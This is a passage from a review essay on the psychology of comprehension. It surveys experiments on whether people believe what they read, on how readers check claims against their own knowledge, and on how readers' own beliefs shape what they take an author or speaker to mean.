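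In the third experiment, students learned facts about an imaginary animal called a glark and then judged sentences about it. They had speed-read some of these sentences about ten seconds earlier without judging them. Speed-reading raised their accuracy on true sentences from 91.6% to 95.9% but lowered it on false ones from 83.1% to 75.5%. Perhaps the speed-read sentences seemed true just because they felt familiar. Gilbert and colleagues reply that students who had already judged a false sentence became more accurate about it, although it must have been just as familiar. But those students could also remember their earlier answer.

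Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone used more realistic texts in *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993). Participants played the part of a trial judge and read two crime reports, in which black type marked true statements and red type marked false ones. The false statements made one crime seem worse and the other less serious. Half the participants also had to look out for a particular digit while they read the false statements. Everyone then recommended prison terms of up to 20 years, and Read the Sequences' *Do We Believe Everything We’re Told?* gives the averages:

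| | False statements made the crime seem worse | False statements excused the crime |
|---|---|---|
| Distracted participants | 11.15 years | 5.83 years |
| Undistracted participants | 7.03 years | 6.03 years |

When sentencing people, the distracted participants seem to have relied partly on statements that they knew, or could easily have known, were false. In another experiment, time pressure had a similar effect on how much participants liked a student they had read about.

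### False statements that tell the reader something

Sperber and colleagues object that participants had no reason to care about the Hopi sentences. If "A monishna is a star" is false, nothing else follows, so a participant might not bother to do anything with the information. They compare this to hearing a radio report about a sport one neither knows nor cares about. A listener forced to guess whether the report was true would probably guess that it was, since the presenter asserted it.

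In 2005, Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov changed the materials to descriptions of people, some of which are informative when false. The Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false?* gives the example "Amy is liberal". Someone who learns that this is false can remember that Amy is conservative and doesn't need to store the original sentence with a "false" tag. By contrast, someone who learns that a person does *not* walk barefoot to work learns almost nothing about them. Hasson and colleagues found Gilbert's pattern only with descriptions that, like the barefoot one, are uninformative when false.

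Kissine still treats vigilance as an optional filter. Mazzarella (2015) reports in *Inferential Pragmatics and Epistemic Vigilance* that Kissine argues it makes no difference if people automatically believe only the claims that don't matter to them. But Gilbert's model covered all claims, and most people who read an opinion column about a bridge probably care at least a little about whether the column is right.

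### Forgetting the label and guessing "true"

Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder questioned the analysis. Someone who has forgotten whether a sentence was true or false has to guess, and may well guess "true", since most of what people tell us is true. Suppose, to simplify, that participants remember a label with probability d and otherwise guess "true" with probability g. The chance of a correct answer is then

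True sentences: d + (1 − d)g

False sentences: d + (1 − d)(1 − g)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that g is 0.8 and a distraction reduces d from 0.6 to 0.3 for both labels. Correct answers fall from 92% to 86% for true sentences and from 68% to 44% for false ones. Anyone who looked only at these scores would think that Spinoza was right, even though the distraction damaged memory for both labels equally.

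Gilbert and colleagues had checked for guessing in two ways. They included some sentences that the students had never seen, and the students called 8% of these false and only 3% true. People also usually hesitate when they are unsure, but the students were no slower to call a false sentence true if a tone had interrupted it. The first check isn't very convincing, because a student who recognises "A twyrin is a doctor" but has forgotten the label might guess differently from one who has never seen the sentence.

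In 2013, Nadarevic and Erdfelder had participants study trivia such as "Manama is the capital of Bahrain". The statements came from "Hans", who was always right, "Paul", who was always wrong, and "Fritz", who was right half the time. Nadarevic and Erdfelder used a more detailed version of the model above to estimate memory separately from guessing. Participants who knew in advance how reliable each source was remembered Hans's and Paul's statements equally well, and Fritz's much less well. This suggests that people tag both truth and falsity, as the Cartesian model says.

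In *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, Nadarevic and Bell (2024) ran a larger test and committed to the analysis beforehand. They showed 208 people 60 advertising claims for invented brands, with a green badge for "true", a red badge for "false", or no badge if nobody had checked the claim. One group saw mostly green badges and the other mostly red. On the Spinozan model, people should remember "true" worse than "false", because a true claim gets no tag and so looks like an unchecked one. The estimated probabilities of remembering the badge were 0.62 for "true" and 0.66 for "false" in the mostly green group, and 0.61 for "true" and 0.57 for "false" in the mostly red group. Neither difference was significant.

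Nadarevic and Bell conclude in favour of the Cartesian model. Their study is good evidence about how people store labels, but they didn't distract participants, and they showed each claim together with its label. So they did not test whether people believe a claim in the instant before they learn it is false.

### False statements in a story

Other researchers have found that false statements can influence people who aren't distracted. In *The Power of the Truth Bias*, Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018) recorded the crime reports and played them to 74 students in Brussels. One actor read the true statements and another read the false ones, and the students knew which was which. Half of the students also had to count forms of the French verb *avoir*.

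Both groups judged the offender more harshly when the false statements made the crime seem worse. The effect was no smaller among undistracted students (0.57 standard deviations, against 0.48 for distracted ones). Pantazi and colleagues also found that people misremembered false statements as true whether or not they were distracted, even when a report contained as many false statements as true ones. The bias was much weaker when the researchers presented the statements as a list. Each statement in a story helps make sense of the next, so a listener may find it hard to remove one and leave the rest intact. *Processing of veracity cues* also describes readers of coherent narratives mistaking false information for true more often than the reverse.

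These results don't fit Gilbert's original account very well, because if it were right, people with attention to spare should have been able to correct their beliefs. The results also give little support to the Cartesian view.

The strong Spinozan claim, that people must believe whatever they understand, now looks doubtful. The best evidence for it came from sentences that participants knew nothing about and had no use for, and guessing may explain much of that evidence. A weaker claim has better support, that a statement people know is false may still influence them later, particularly if it was part of a story. All these researchers questioned participants after the reading was finished, so they had to infer what participants believed at the moment of understanding.

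### Checking a text while reading it

Both models place judgement after understanding. Tobias Richter, Sascha Schroeder and Britta Wöhrmann thought judgement and understanding might happen together. In 2009 they repeated Gilbert's procedure with statements about everyday things. They found Gilbert's pattern with statements few people know much about, such as "Toothpaste contains sulfur", but distraction did no harm with statements most people know to be false, such as "Soft soap is edible".

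They then tested whether people check if a sentence is true even when they have no reason to. Participants saw a sentence one word at a time and sometimes had to say whether the latest word was spelled correctly. They took longer to answer "yes" to a correctly spelled word if it completed a false sentence, such as "edible" in "Soft soap is edible". Although the question was only about spelling, participants had apparently noticed that the sentence was false, and this interfered with answering "yes".

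Psychologists call this routine checking *validation*. Edward O'Brien and Anne Cook describe it as one of three processes that run without deliberate effort. The words on the page reactivate related memories, the reader connects the new information with those memories, and the reader checks whether the two are consistent. All three processes can continue after the reader's eyes have moved on.

Readers can check a claim against what they know very quickly. Peter Hagoort and colleagues recorded the brain activity of Dutch people as they read that Dutch trains are yellow (true), white (false) or sour (absurd). "White" and "sour" both produced a larger N400, a brain response to words that fit badly, than "yellow" did, and the response began equally early for both. Hagoort and colleagues concluded that readers start to use their knowledge of the world about 300 milliseconds after a word appears,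 as early as they use their knowledge of what words mean.

Readers check claims against their opinions too. Michael Gilead and colleagues asked people whether sentences such as "The Internet has made people more sociable" were grammatical. People said "yes" faster to sentences they agreed with.

Abendroth and Richter (2026), in *More than true or false*, separated agreement from truth in four experiments on public controversies that involve science. For example, the false claim that German biomass could meet all of Germany's current demand for fuel suits supporters of biofuels, while a true claim about clearing rainforest to grow the crops suits opponents. Participants judging whether claims were true made more mistakes with false claims that suited their own side. They also took longer to correctly judge these claims and true claims that suited the other side.

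Abendroth and Richter also used an indirect task, like the spelling task, in which participants didn't have to judge whether claims were true. False claims that went against participants' views slowed their "yes" responses, but false claims that supported their views made no significant difference. A final experiment with 226 people, which controlled for what each participant already knew, had similar results. So readers' opinions can affect even the checking they do unintentionally, and readers may miss a false claim because it supports their view.

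### What a delay can and cannot reveal

Someone who slows down at "Soft soap is edible" must already have worked out roughly what the sentence means, since its falsity depends on its meaning. The delay therefore suggests that people start to evaluate a sentence before they have finished understanding it. Mazzarella points out that this counts against both models, because both treat checking as a later and more demanding stage. A Spinozan could reply that the delay is the time it takes to unbelieve the sentence, and response times alone can't rule this out.

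They are even less informative about the meaning the reader infers. Suppose our reader, who thinks the bridge was a waste, pauses for half a second at "money well spent". The reader may have decided that the columnist is wrong, lying or being ironic, or may suspect a misprint. The pause is compatible with every row of the table of five versions of the column. Even the N400 began at the same time for a false sentence about trains as for an absurd one.

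Most of the sentences in these experiments also had no real author. A psychologist put "Soft soap is edible" on a screen, and the participants probably didn't wonder who believed it. Richter and Johanna Maier have proposed that readers give less attention to information that seems implausible, and are less likely to include it in their mental picture of what a text describes. If so, disagreement might make readers forget that an author made a claim. But to find out what readers think an author means, researchers have to ask them about the author, and the wording of the question matters a lot.

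### Did Denise mean "not all"?

Suppose you gave a speech at a small political meeting. Denise, who was there with six other people, tells you, "Some people hated your speech." Is it possible that everybody hated it?

Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues asked participants questions like this in 2009 and 2011. Linguists call the step from "some" to "not all", as with Laura's letters, a *scalar inference*. In the 2009 study, when participants heard that some people hated their work, 42% thought it possible that everybody did. When they heard that some people loved it, only 17% thought it possible that everybody did.

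Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that people are less likely to take "some" to mean "not all" when the news is bad. A listener may think the speaker chose "some" over "all" to be tactful, and so may not infer "not all". In 2011 they also reported that people who answered "yes" after bad news took longer to respond, which they attributed to the extra work of interpreting a polite remark.

Mazzarella objects that the question is about the audience and not about Denise. Someone could understand Denise to mean that not everybody hated the speech, decide that she is just being kind, and conclude that everybody probably did. In one of Mazzarella's examples, Henry is in the kitchen when Jane calls to him that some of their guests have arrived. They have agreed that he will start the pasta when everyone is there, so he takes her to mean that not everyone has arrived. But through the window he can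 see cars that Jane can't, and he concludes that all the guests have probably come. If we asked Henry whether it was possible that everyone had arrived, he would say "yes", even though he understood what Jane meant.

At least three kinds of listener would therefore answer "yes" to the question about the speech:

| What the listener thinks of Denise | Inferred meaning | Attributed belief | Listener's own opinion |
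|---|---|---|---|
| She is being tactfully vague | some, perhaps all | perhaps all | perhaps all |
| She is telling a kind lie | not all | perhaps all | perhaps all |
| She is sincere but may be mistaken | not all | not all | perhaps all |

Bonnefon and colleagues assumed that their participants belonged in the first row, but Mazzarella thinks that many belonged in the second. Some of Bonnefon and colleagues' own data support Mazzarella. When they told people that Denise knew all six listeners had hated the speech, people rated her saying "some" as kind but also as inaccurate and dishonest. If they had thought she was politely conveying "all", they would have had little reason to call her dishonest. But people might also call a speaker dishonest for being deliberately vague, which would put them in the first row.

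### The redesigned experiments

Mazzarella, Trouche and colleagues (2018), in *Believing What You're Told*, tried to distinguish the two explanations by timing. Bonnefon and colleagues had shown Denise's remark and the question together, so they couldn't tell which had slowed people down. Mazzarella and colleagues showed the two on separate screens. People who go on to answer "yes" should spend longer on the remark if politeness makes "some" harder to interpret, and longer on the question if they understand the remark normally and then doubt it.

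In the first study, which had 292 participants after exclusions, the speaker was thinking of giving the same speech again. Participants also judged whether Denise *meant* that the speaker should do so. Only 7% said she did when her remark was "Some people hated your speech", compared with 64% when it was "Some people loved your speech". The two remarks are therefore not exact opposites, since the first is discouraging however many people "some" covers, while the second is encouraging only if it covers enough of them.

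In the second study, with 294 participants, the speaker simply wanted to know how the audience had reacted, and Denise had talked to all six of the others afterwards. This made "not all" a more natural reading, because if the answer had been "all", Denise would have known and the speaker would have wanted to hear it.

| Share who thought it possible that everybody did | "Some people hated…" | "Some people loved…" |
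|---|---|---|
| Bonnefon and colleagues, 2009 | 42% | 17% |
| Bonnefon and colleagues, 2011 | 55% | 27% |
| Mazzarella and colleagues, first study | 45% | 32% |
| Mazzarella and colleagues, second study | 45% | 12.5% |

So the original effect is reliable, and it was larger when Denise was well informed. Most people now ruled out "all" after "loved", but nearly half still didn't after "hated". Their doubts therefore can't have been mainly about how much Denise knew.

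In both studies, people spent about three seconds on Denise's remark, regardless of what she said or how they later answered. Their times differed on the next screen, which showed the question. When Denise said "hated", people who answered "yes" took 5.2 seconds over the question in the first study and 5.6 in the second, compared with 4.6 for those who answered "no". When she said "loved", people who answered "yes" were slightly faster than those who answered "no" in both studies.

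Mazzarella and colleagues predicted this pattern, but it is not strong. The crucial test, whether "yes" was delayed more after "hated" than after "loved", narrowly missed significance in both studies (p = 0.06 and p = 0.08). A further analysis of the second study gave a significant result. After "hated", each extra second spent on the question raised the odds of a "yes" by a factor of about 1.4, while extra time on the remark had no reliable effect.

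The separate screens may not fully separate the two processes, either. If O'Brien and Cook are right that readers keep processing a sentence after moving past it, some people may still have been working out what Denise meant when they reached the question. The question might also have made them reconsider.

Mazzarella and colleagues have shown that the original question can't tell us what people took Denise to mean. They haven't shown that most people took her to mean "not all", because they never asked. Their question about Denise's meaning concerned whether to repeat the speech. A direct test would need three questions:

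- Is Denise telling you that some people didn't hate your speech?
- Does Denise think that some people didn't hate it?
- Do *you* think that some people didn't hate it?

A listener who suspects a kind lie would answer "yes" to the first question and probably "no" to the other two. One who thinks Denise is being vague would answer "no" to the first. It might be best to ask each group only one question, since anyone who reads all three will notice that the answers could differ, and may then suspect Denise of a lie they hadn't considered.

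## Experiments on how readers' knowledge and opinions change the meaning they infer

In Mazzarella's invented example, Henry could see cars that Jane couldn't. He used them to decide whether all the guests had come but, correctly, not to decide what Jane meant. Experiments with real people have had more mixed results. In some, participants know a fact that another person doesn't. In others, researchers measure what participants believe about the subject of a remark, or vary what participants know about the speaker's opinions.

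### Mark's message to June

In experiments published in 1994, the psychologist Boaz Keysar asked people to read short stories. In one, Mark wants to take his parents out to dinner, and his office mate June recommends an Italian restaurant where she has just had a marvellous meal. Mark and his parents find the food unimpressive and the service mediocre. The next morning he tells June, "You wanted to know about the restaurant, well, marvelous, just marvelous." In another version, the dinner is good and everything else is the same.

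Participants judged whether June would think Mark was being sarcastic. June doesn't know how the dinner went, so participants should have given the same answer whichever version they read. But those who had read about the bad dinner were more likely to expect her to notice sarcasm. *Illusion of Transparency*, an essay on these experiments, reports that 59% of this group expected her to.

Keysar called this the *illusory transparency of intention*. Once readers have decided what Mark means, his words seem to them to have that meaning, and they underestimate how ambiguous the message is to someone who knows less. Another possible explanation was that readers imagined Mark speaking in a sarcastic voice, which June would have heard. To test this, Keysar had Mark leave June a note instead, and the difference was the same. The difference grew when people had to answer as fast as they could. Keysar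 concluded that people start from their own interpretation and then take time to correct it for what June knows.

In a later experiment, Mark hated the restaurant but didn't want June to feel bad, so his praise was a white lie. Participants rated how much sarcasm June would perceive, with higher numbers meaning more. The average was about 6.5 when Mark was being sarcastic, 4.6 when he had enjoyed the dinner, and 4.4 when he was telling the white lie. So participants assumed that June would recognise what Mark wanted to convey, rather than simply assuming that she knew what they knew about the food.

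### Whether June would have suspected sarcasm anyway

In *Illusory transparency revisited*, Gerrig, Ohaeri and Brennan (2000) repeated Keysar's experiment with his original stories and got the same result. They then added control stories that didn't say how the dinner went. People who read these were just as likely to judge the remark sarcastic as people who knew the dinner was bad. Perhaps "marvelous, just marvelous" sounds sarcastic on its own, and June would have suspected sarcasm from the words alone.

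But Keysar measured the difference between the good and bad dinners, and the control stories don't remove that difference. If the remark sounds sarcastic by itself, reading about a good dinner probably made people expect June to find it sincere. June didn't know about the good dinner either, so these readers were still using information she lacked.

The critics' better argument is that a cooperative and rational person who is sarcastic to a colleague normally expects the colleague to notice. A reader who knows that Mark is being sarcastic can therefore reasonably conclude that June will probably notice, since otherwise he would have chosen different words. When Gerrig and colleagues gave the characters a motive for concealing what they meant, in their third experiment, readers made appropriate use of the information that only the readers had. Keysar's white-lie result fits this explanation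 as well as his own, since a cooperative liar chooses words that will seem sincere.

Keysar replied in the same issue with *Does June Understand What Mark Means Because He Means It?* In *What can we conclude from speakers behaving badly?* (2000), his critics answered that he had left some of their data unexplained. People's judgements had varied greatly from one experiment to another, and the critics attributed this to *demand characteristics*, cues that suggest what answer the researchers want. They also doubted that anyone could learn much about communication from characters who behave as oddly as Mark.

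In *Who Knows What?*, Klin and Weingartner (2009) tested cases in which someone other than the intended recipient reads the message. Participants still assumed that this person would understand it as the writer had intended. This counts against the simplest version of the critics' argument, because Mark can't have chosen his words to suit a stranger who picks up the note. But readers may expect a sensible writer to be clear to anyone.

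Klin and Weingartner weighed the cooperative explanation against a general bias that makes alternatives hard to see once people have settled on one interpretation of something ambiguous. Another experiment by Keysar, with Bridget Bly, supports the general bias. They taught people the obsolete idiom "the goose hangs high", telling some that it meant the future looked promising and others that it meant the future looked gloomy. Each group thought that someone who didn't know the idiom would be more likely to guess the meaning that group had learned. No speaker had chosen the idiom to suit a listener, so an assumption that speakers are cooperative can't easily explain this result.

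Deliens, Antoniou and colleagues (2017), in *Perspective-taking and frugal strategies*, noticed another gap in the earlier work. Sarcasm may simply be harder to judge than sincerity, even when everyone has the same information. They compared three kinds of story about a woman called Anaïs, who leaves voicemail messages for her friends in a neutral tone:

- Anaïs enjoys something and says so.
- Anaïs sends her friend Clemence a postcard calling a hotel dodgy, ugly and dirty, then leaves a message calling it charming and impeccably clean. Clemence has enough information to recognise the sarcasm.
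- Anaïs sits through a dull dance class, then tells her friend Helen that it was great. Helen has no way of knowing that the class was dull.

Participants had to say whether the friend would perceive the message as sarcastic. The approximate shares of correct answers were:

| What the friend can tell | Correct answer | No time limit (76 people) | Three-second limit (70 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
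| Anaïs had a good experience and says so | not sarcastic | 92% | 82% |
| The friend knows the praise is false | sarcastic | 64% | 68% |
| Only the participant knows the praise is false | not sarcastic | 57% | 47% |

Without a time limit, most of the difficulty seems to come from sarcasm itself. People did poorly even when the friend had all the information, and the further drop when she didn't was not statistically significant. Under time pressure the drop was clear, as Keysar would have predicted. Each kind of story had its own five scenarios, so part of the difference may come from the particular stories. When Anaïs used a sarcastic tone in other scenarios, about nine in ten answers were "sarcastic", regardless of what the friend knew. Readers of a newspaper column have no tone of voice to rely on.

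Authors can also overestimate how clear they are. The Multilingualism and Decision-Making Lab's *All research*, a collection of papers from Keysar's laboratory, describes people who tried to get across one meaning of an ambiguous sentence, such as "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle", in which either person could be cycling. The speakers usually thought they had been clearer than they were. People who write sarcastic emails likewise "hear" the sarcasm as they type. So the bridge columnist's confidence that every reader will catch a joke is weak evidence that they will.

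### Knowing something the speaker doesn't

Mark knows how his dinner went, so participants were right to use that information when they interpreted him. Any mistake they made was about June. This reasoning doesn't apply when a reader knows something that the author doesn't.

Suppose John opens the door to Mary, a friend of his daughter's, who asks, "Is she ready?" John's daughter and wife are both getting ready, but Mary doesn't know that his wife is, so she must mean the daughter. In 1997 Keysar and colleagues reported an experiment modelled on this situation. People were slower to answer correctly and made more mistakes when something only they knew meant that "she" could also refer to someone else.

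In the experiments behind *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, Keysar and colleagues also tracked people's eyes as they followed a speaker's instructions to move objects around a grid. For example, both people could see a medium candle and a large one, but only the listener could see a third, smaller candle. A speaker who asked for "the small candle" therefore had to mean the medium one. Listeners often looked first at the candle hidden from the speaker. *Evidence against egocentric prediction during language comprehension* (Corps, Yang and Pickering, 2023) reports that listeners reached for such hidden objects nearly a quarter of the time.

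This is the closest these experiments come to a reader who mistakes "the bridge is paying its way" for a reference to toll figures that the columnist has never seen. But it concerns which object the words refer to. The hidden candle also fits "the small candle" better than the intended one does, so the listener has to resist the most obvious meaning of the words as well as their own point of view.

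Listeners are better at taking into account what a speaker can see when they are predicting what the speaker will say next. Dale Barr found in 2008 that before listeners heard the name of an object, they were four times as likely to look at an object both people could see as at one only they could see. But once they heard the name, hidden objects with similar-sounding names still distracted them. They seem to have known what the speaker was likely to talk about without being able to use that knowledge fully as they recognised the word.

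Corps and colleagues asked whether listeners rely on their own preferences when they have little idea what to expect. Thirty-two students, half men and half women, heard sentences such as "They would like to wear the nice…" while looking at pictures of a tie, a dress, a drill and a hairdryer. Because the sentences used "they", listeners could not tell the gender of the person who wanted to wear something. If listeners predicted from their own point of view, the men would look more at the tie and the women more at the dress.

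About half a second after the verb began, both men and women were looking more at the tie and the dress than at the drill and the hairdryer, but they never favoured the one that matched their own gender. The result was the same when Corps and colleagues analysed only the trials in which the listener and the speaker had different genders, so the speaker's voice had not hidden a preference for the matching object. The students hadn't been asked what they liked to wear, but in an earlier experiment people who heard "You would like to wear…" did tend to look at the object that matched their own gender.

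The experiment found no effect, but with only 32 people it can't rule out a small one, and a taste for ties is very different from a firm opinion about public spending. Still, it does show that when people don't know something about someone, they don't automatically assume that person is like them. It also suggests that Keysar's findings have more to do with interpreting words than with expectations about people.

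### How listeners build a picture of a speaker

Listeners also keep track of who said what. Kronmüller and Guerra (2020), in *Processing Speaker-Specific Information in Two Stages During the Interpretation of Referential Precedents*, describe an experiment in which a speaker called an odd object "the silver pipe". If the same speaker later called it "the shiny cylinder", listeners took longer to find it than if a different speaker, who hadn't heard the old name, used the new one. When speakers stop using a name they had for an object, they seem to mean a different object.

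Researchers have long disagreed about whether listeners combine what the speaker knows with the words from the start, or first interpret the words alone and then use what the speaker knows to correct mistakes. Kronmüller and Guerra's eye-tracking study suggests a compromise. They found two separate moments at which information about the speaker mattered. They propose that the speaker's voice or face first brings back memories of what that person has said, and that reasoning about what the speaker knows or believes comes later and takes more effort.

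A byline might work in a similar way. A reader who sees the satirist's name above the bridge column may remember old jokes before thinking about what the satirist could believe about this bridge. But these experiments didn't involve reading, and a reader doesn't hear the author's voice.

Wu and Cai (2026), in *Speaker effects in language comprehension*, review findings on how a speaker's identity changes how people understand what is said. A listener may think of a middle-aged man at work when a colleague mentions "Kevin", but of a boy in their son's class when their young son says the name. It seems natural for a little girl to say that she can't sleep without her teddy bear, but strange for a grown man to. Wu and Cai argue that listeners start with broad expectations about people of a certain age, sex or background, and refine them into a picture of the individual as that person talks.

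A reader could form a prior about the columnist in the same way, starting with what people who share that newspaper's politics usually think about bridges. An opponent who has read the column every week for ten years may have the best prior.

### Inferring what a speaker takes for granted

If someone says that Sam knows it's raining, we can conclude that it is raining, because nobody can know something false. When someone asks "Does Sam know that it's raining?" or says "Sam doesn't know that it's raining", they haven't claimed that Sam knows it, but most listeners still conclude that the speaker thinks it's raining. Readers make the same inference, called projection, when a columnist asks whether the mayor regrets that the bridge cost twice its budget.

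Linguists have usually held that a content either projects or doesn't. More recent experiments suggest that projection is a matter of degree, and that plausibility could affect its strength. "Did John discover that Kim flew to New York?" suggests fairly strongly that the speaker thinks Kim flew to New York. Replacing "New York" with "the moon" weakens the suggestion.

Degen and Tonhauser (2021), in *Prior Beliefs Modulate Projection*, tested how readers' prior beliefs change the meaning they infer. They used 20 clauses, such as "Julian dances salsa", and 20 verbs and similar expressions, such as "know", "discover", "announce" and "be annoyed". They paired each clause with two facts, one of which made the clause more likely to be true than the other did. For example, some participants read that Julian is Cuban and others that he is German.

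Each participant did two tasks, in random order. In one, they read the fact about Julian and used a slider to rate how likely it was that he dances salsa, from "impossible" (0) to "definitely" (1). In the other, they imagined walking into the kitchen at a party and overhearing someone ask a question, such as Nora asking, "Does Sandra know that Julian dances salsa?" They saw the fact again and used a slider from "no" (0) to "yes" (1) to say whether Nora was certain that Julian dances salsa.

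Degen and Tonhauser analysed the answers of 286 people. As intended, the more favourable fact raised the average likelihood rating, by 0.45. It also raised the average rating of the speaker's certainty by 0.14. The researchers then compared each person's certainty ratings with their own likelihood ratings and found a slope of 0.28. So a participant whose belief that Julian dances salsa was half the slider's length higher than another's would, on average, rate Nora's certainty about 0.14 higher.

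If participants had only been reporting their own beliefs, the slope would have been close to 1. The verb also mattered a lot. People took the speaker to be more certain after "be annoyed" than after "discover", and more certain after "discover" than after "announce". But participants' own beliefs had an effect whatever the verb was.

Participants' own beliefs predicted their answers better than average beliefs did. Degen and Tonhauser compared three statistical models using a score on which lower is better. A model that used only whether the participant had seen the more favourable fact scored 2654. One that used the average likelihood rating for each content and fact scored 2586, and one that used each participant's own rating scored 2291.

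People who did both tasks might have tried to make their answers consistent, so Degen and Tonhauser repeated the experiment with 75 people who rated only likelihood and 266 who rated only certainty. The first group's average likelihood ratings predicted the second group's certainty ratings, with a slope of 0.34, so the general effect doesn't depend on giving both tasks to the same people. But this second experiment can't test whether individual beliefs predict certainty better than averages do, because the people who rated certainty didn't rate likelihood. Some of the advantage that individual ratings had over averages in the first experiment could still come from people remembering where they had put the other slider.

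### Whose belief the participants were using

Degen and Tonhauser conclude that the more listeners believe something, the more they take the speaker to believe it. This could result from the shortcut in the probability calculation, in which readers put their own opinion in place of the author's, or from at least two more reasonable processes.

Participants may have assumed that Nora knew Julian was Cuban. They saw it stated as a fact on the screen, they were told to take it into account, and people at a party often know where their friends come from. If Nora knew it, she had the same reason as the participants to think Julian dances salsa. A participant who thinks nearly all Cubans dance salsa may also think this is common knowledge, and so expect Nora to believe it too. That would explain why individual beliefs predicted the answers so well, even if no one confused their own view with Nora's.

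Participants may also have assumed that Nora had seen Julian dance, in which case it doesn't matter whether she knew he was Cuban. If Julian is Cuban, he is more likely to dance salsa, and if he dances salsa, his friends are more likely to have noticed. A participant who reasons like this uses Julian's being Cuban to estimate whether he dances salsa, and then uses that estimate to infer what Nora believes. The reader of the bridge column does the same through P(B | p) and P(B | not p). But Nora can see whether Julian dances, whereas the columnist can't see whether a bridge was worth its cost, so we should be able to infer more from the facts about Nora's beliefs than about the columnist's.

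Degen and Tonhauser describe an experiment by Taylor Mahler that isolates the effect of the speaker's beliefs much better. Participants read that Cindy had said, at a meeting of either the College Republicans or the College Democrats, "Ben doesn't know that Obama improved the American economy." In another version, she said "damaged" instead of "improved." Participants took Cindy to be more committed to the claim about Obama when it suited her party. They could infer her likely opinion from the club, but they learned nothing new about the economy from it. A Republican participant could believe that Obama had damaged the economy and still conclude that a Democratic Cindy thought he had improved it.

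Alexandra Lorson tried to change people's expectations with gender stereotypes and found no effect. Her participants read questions such as "Did James stop working as a plumber?" and "Did Linda stop working as a plumber?" Plumbers are more often men, so she expected people to be more confident that the speaker thought James had been a plumber than that Linda had.

Degen and Tonhauser list several differences that could explain why Mahler found an effect and Lorson didn't. Mahler used verbs like "know" in denials and stated the speaker's political party outright. Lorson used "stop" in questions and indicated the speaker's gender through a first name. Degen and Tonhauser found their effect with questions, so questions can't be the explanation, but any of the other differences could be.

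It may also matter that people who ask whether Linda has stopped working as a plumber usually know Linda. They would be unlikely to ask if they were only guessing from how many women are plumbers, so the question is strong evidence that the speaker thinks Linda was a plumber, and a stereotype adds little. Cindy's remark about Obama, however, is a matter of political opinion, and her party is some of the best evidence available about what she thinks.

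### Essays that somebody told the writer to write

Readers can also give an author's words too much weight. In a 1967 study, Edward Jones and Victor Harris had American students read a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly by another student. Some essays defended Castro and others attacked him. The researchers told some readers that the writer had chosen a side freely, and others that an instructor had assigned it. All the readers then estimated the writer's real attitude on a scale from 10 (against Castro) to 70 (for him).

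| | Essay defends Castro | Essay attacks Castro |
|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 |
| Instructor assigned the side | 44.1 | 22.9 |

Assigning the essays halved the gap between readers' ratings of the pro-Castro and anti-Castro writers, from about 42 points to 21, so readers did take the assignment into account. But an assigned essay should reveal very little about its writer's beliefs, and readers still thought the students told to defend Castro were much more favourable to him than those told to attack him. Psychologists call this *correspondence bias*, the tendency to explain what people do by their character or opinions even when circumstances explain it well enough.

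Readers of an assigned essay understood what it meant but misjudged what its writer believed, because they treated an exercise too much like a sincere statement. This mistake is different from assuming that an author shares one's own opinion. Few American students in the 1960s admired Castro, so readers who relied only on their own opinion would have guessed that most writers opposed him, whatever the essay said.

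Readers' estimates of a writer's opinion varied most when the writer had been told to express an unpopular view. Jones and Harris reported that this variation depended partly on the reader's own attitude to the issue. We would expect this from the probability calculation, because an assigned essay is weak evidence of the writer's opinion, so the reader's prior matters more.

Later experiments have supported the basic result. In 1974 Melvin Snyder and Jones had participants write essays on an assigned side before reading someone else's. The participants still thought that the other person's essay reflected that person's views. In a 1986 study by Daniel Gilbert and Jones, participants themselves chose which of two prepared political answers another person would read aloud, and still took the answers as evidence of that person's politics. Christopher Bauman and Linda Skitka later found the bias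 in a broad sample of American adults, though far from all of them showed it.

Readers have some reason to make this inference. People usually argue better for things they believe, so a fluent and confident defence of Castro is some evidence that the writer likes him. Jones and Harris also found that when a writer had to take a side and produced an equivocal essay, readers concluded that the writer opposed that side. It is hard to say how much weight an essay deserves, because readers would need to know how well people write when they disagree with what they are arguing, and few have had the chance to learn this.

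### An experiment that would separate the two

A small change to Degen and Tonhauser's experiment would show whether participants were using their own beliefs or the ones they attributed to Nora. Participants would read that Nora has never met Julian or seen him dance. In one condition, they would also read, "Julian is Cuban, but Nora thinks he is German." In a second, Julian would be German and Nora would think he is Cuban. In the other two, Nora would be right about where he comes from. Participants would then hear Nora ask whether Sandra knows that Julian dances salsa.

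| Julian is… | Nora thinks he is… | Nora's certainty, if participants use their own belief | Nora's certainty, if participants use what Nora thinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban | Cuban | higher | higher |
| Cuban | German | higher | lower |
| German | Cuban | lower | higher |
| German | German | lower | lower |

Only the two middle rows distinguish the explanations. Degen and Tonhauser did not tell participants what the speaker knew, so participants could reasonably assume that their situation matched the first or last row.

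The bridge column would need a slightly different design, because opinions about public spending don't follow from a single fact. Researchers could give half the readers an engineer's report that makes the bridge look like a bargain, and the other half a report that makes it look like a waste. Everyone would learn that the report came out after the columnist had finished writing. Separately, half would see old columns in favour of the bridge and half would see old columns against it. All of them would then read the sentence "The new bridge was money well spent", which is short enough that readers could take it as ironic.

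Even a perfectly rational reader might let the report affect the answer a little. If the bridge really is a bargain, a sensible columnist may have seen other signs of it. The researchers would therefore need a comparison group that reads the report and the old columns, but not the new sentence, and says what the columnist probably thinks of the bridge. They could then fit the equation

A = β₀ + β₁O + β₂E

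where A is the belief that readers attribute to the columnist after reading the sentence, O is what readers think of the bridge, and E is what the comparison group, given the same report and old columns, expected the columnist to think. If readers keep the two apart, β₁ should be close to zero. If they put their own opinion in the columnist's place, β₁ should be large and β₂ small. A separate question about what the columnist is *claiming* would show whether any effect of O comes from seeing irony or from suspecting a lie.

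Each existing study covers part of this. Mahler varied what the speaker was likely to believe, but not what participants believed. Degen and Tonhauser measured what participants believed, but not what they expected of the speaker. Deliens and colleagues compared private with shared information, but asked about a message's recipient rather than its author.

Corps and colleagues had the closest design, because they crossed the listener's gender with the speaker's and could look separately at the cases where the two differed. Jones and Harris came closest in subject matter. In one part of their study, they varied the group the writer came from, which changed what readers would expect the writer to think, and they also knew the readers' own attitudes. But they didn't assign those attitudes at random, and readers with different opinions about Castro may differ in many other ways, including how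 many of his admirers they have met.

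## Studies of satire, news and political opponents

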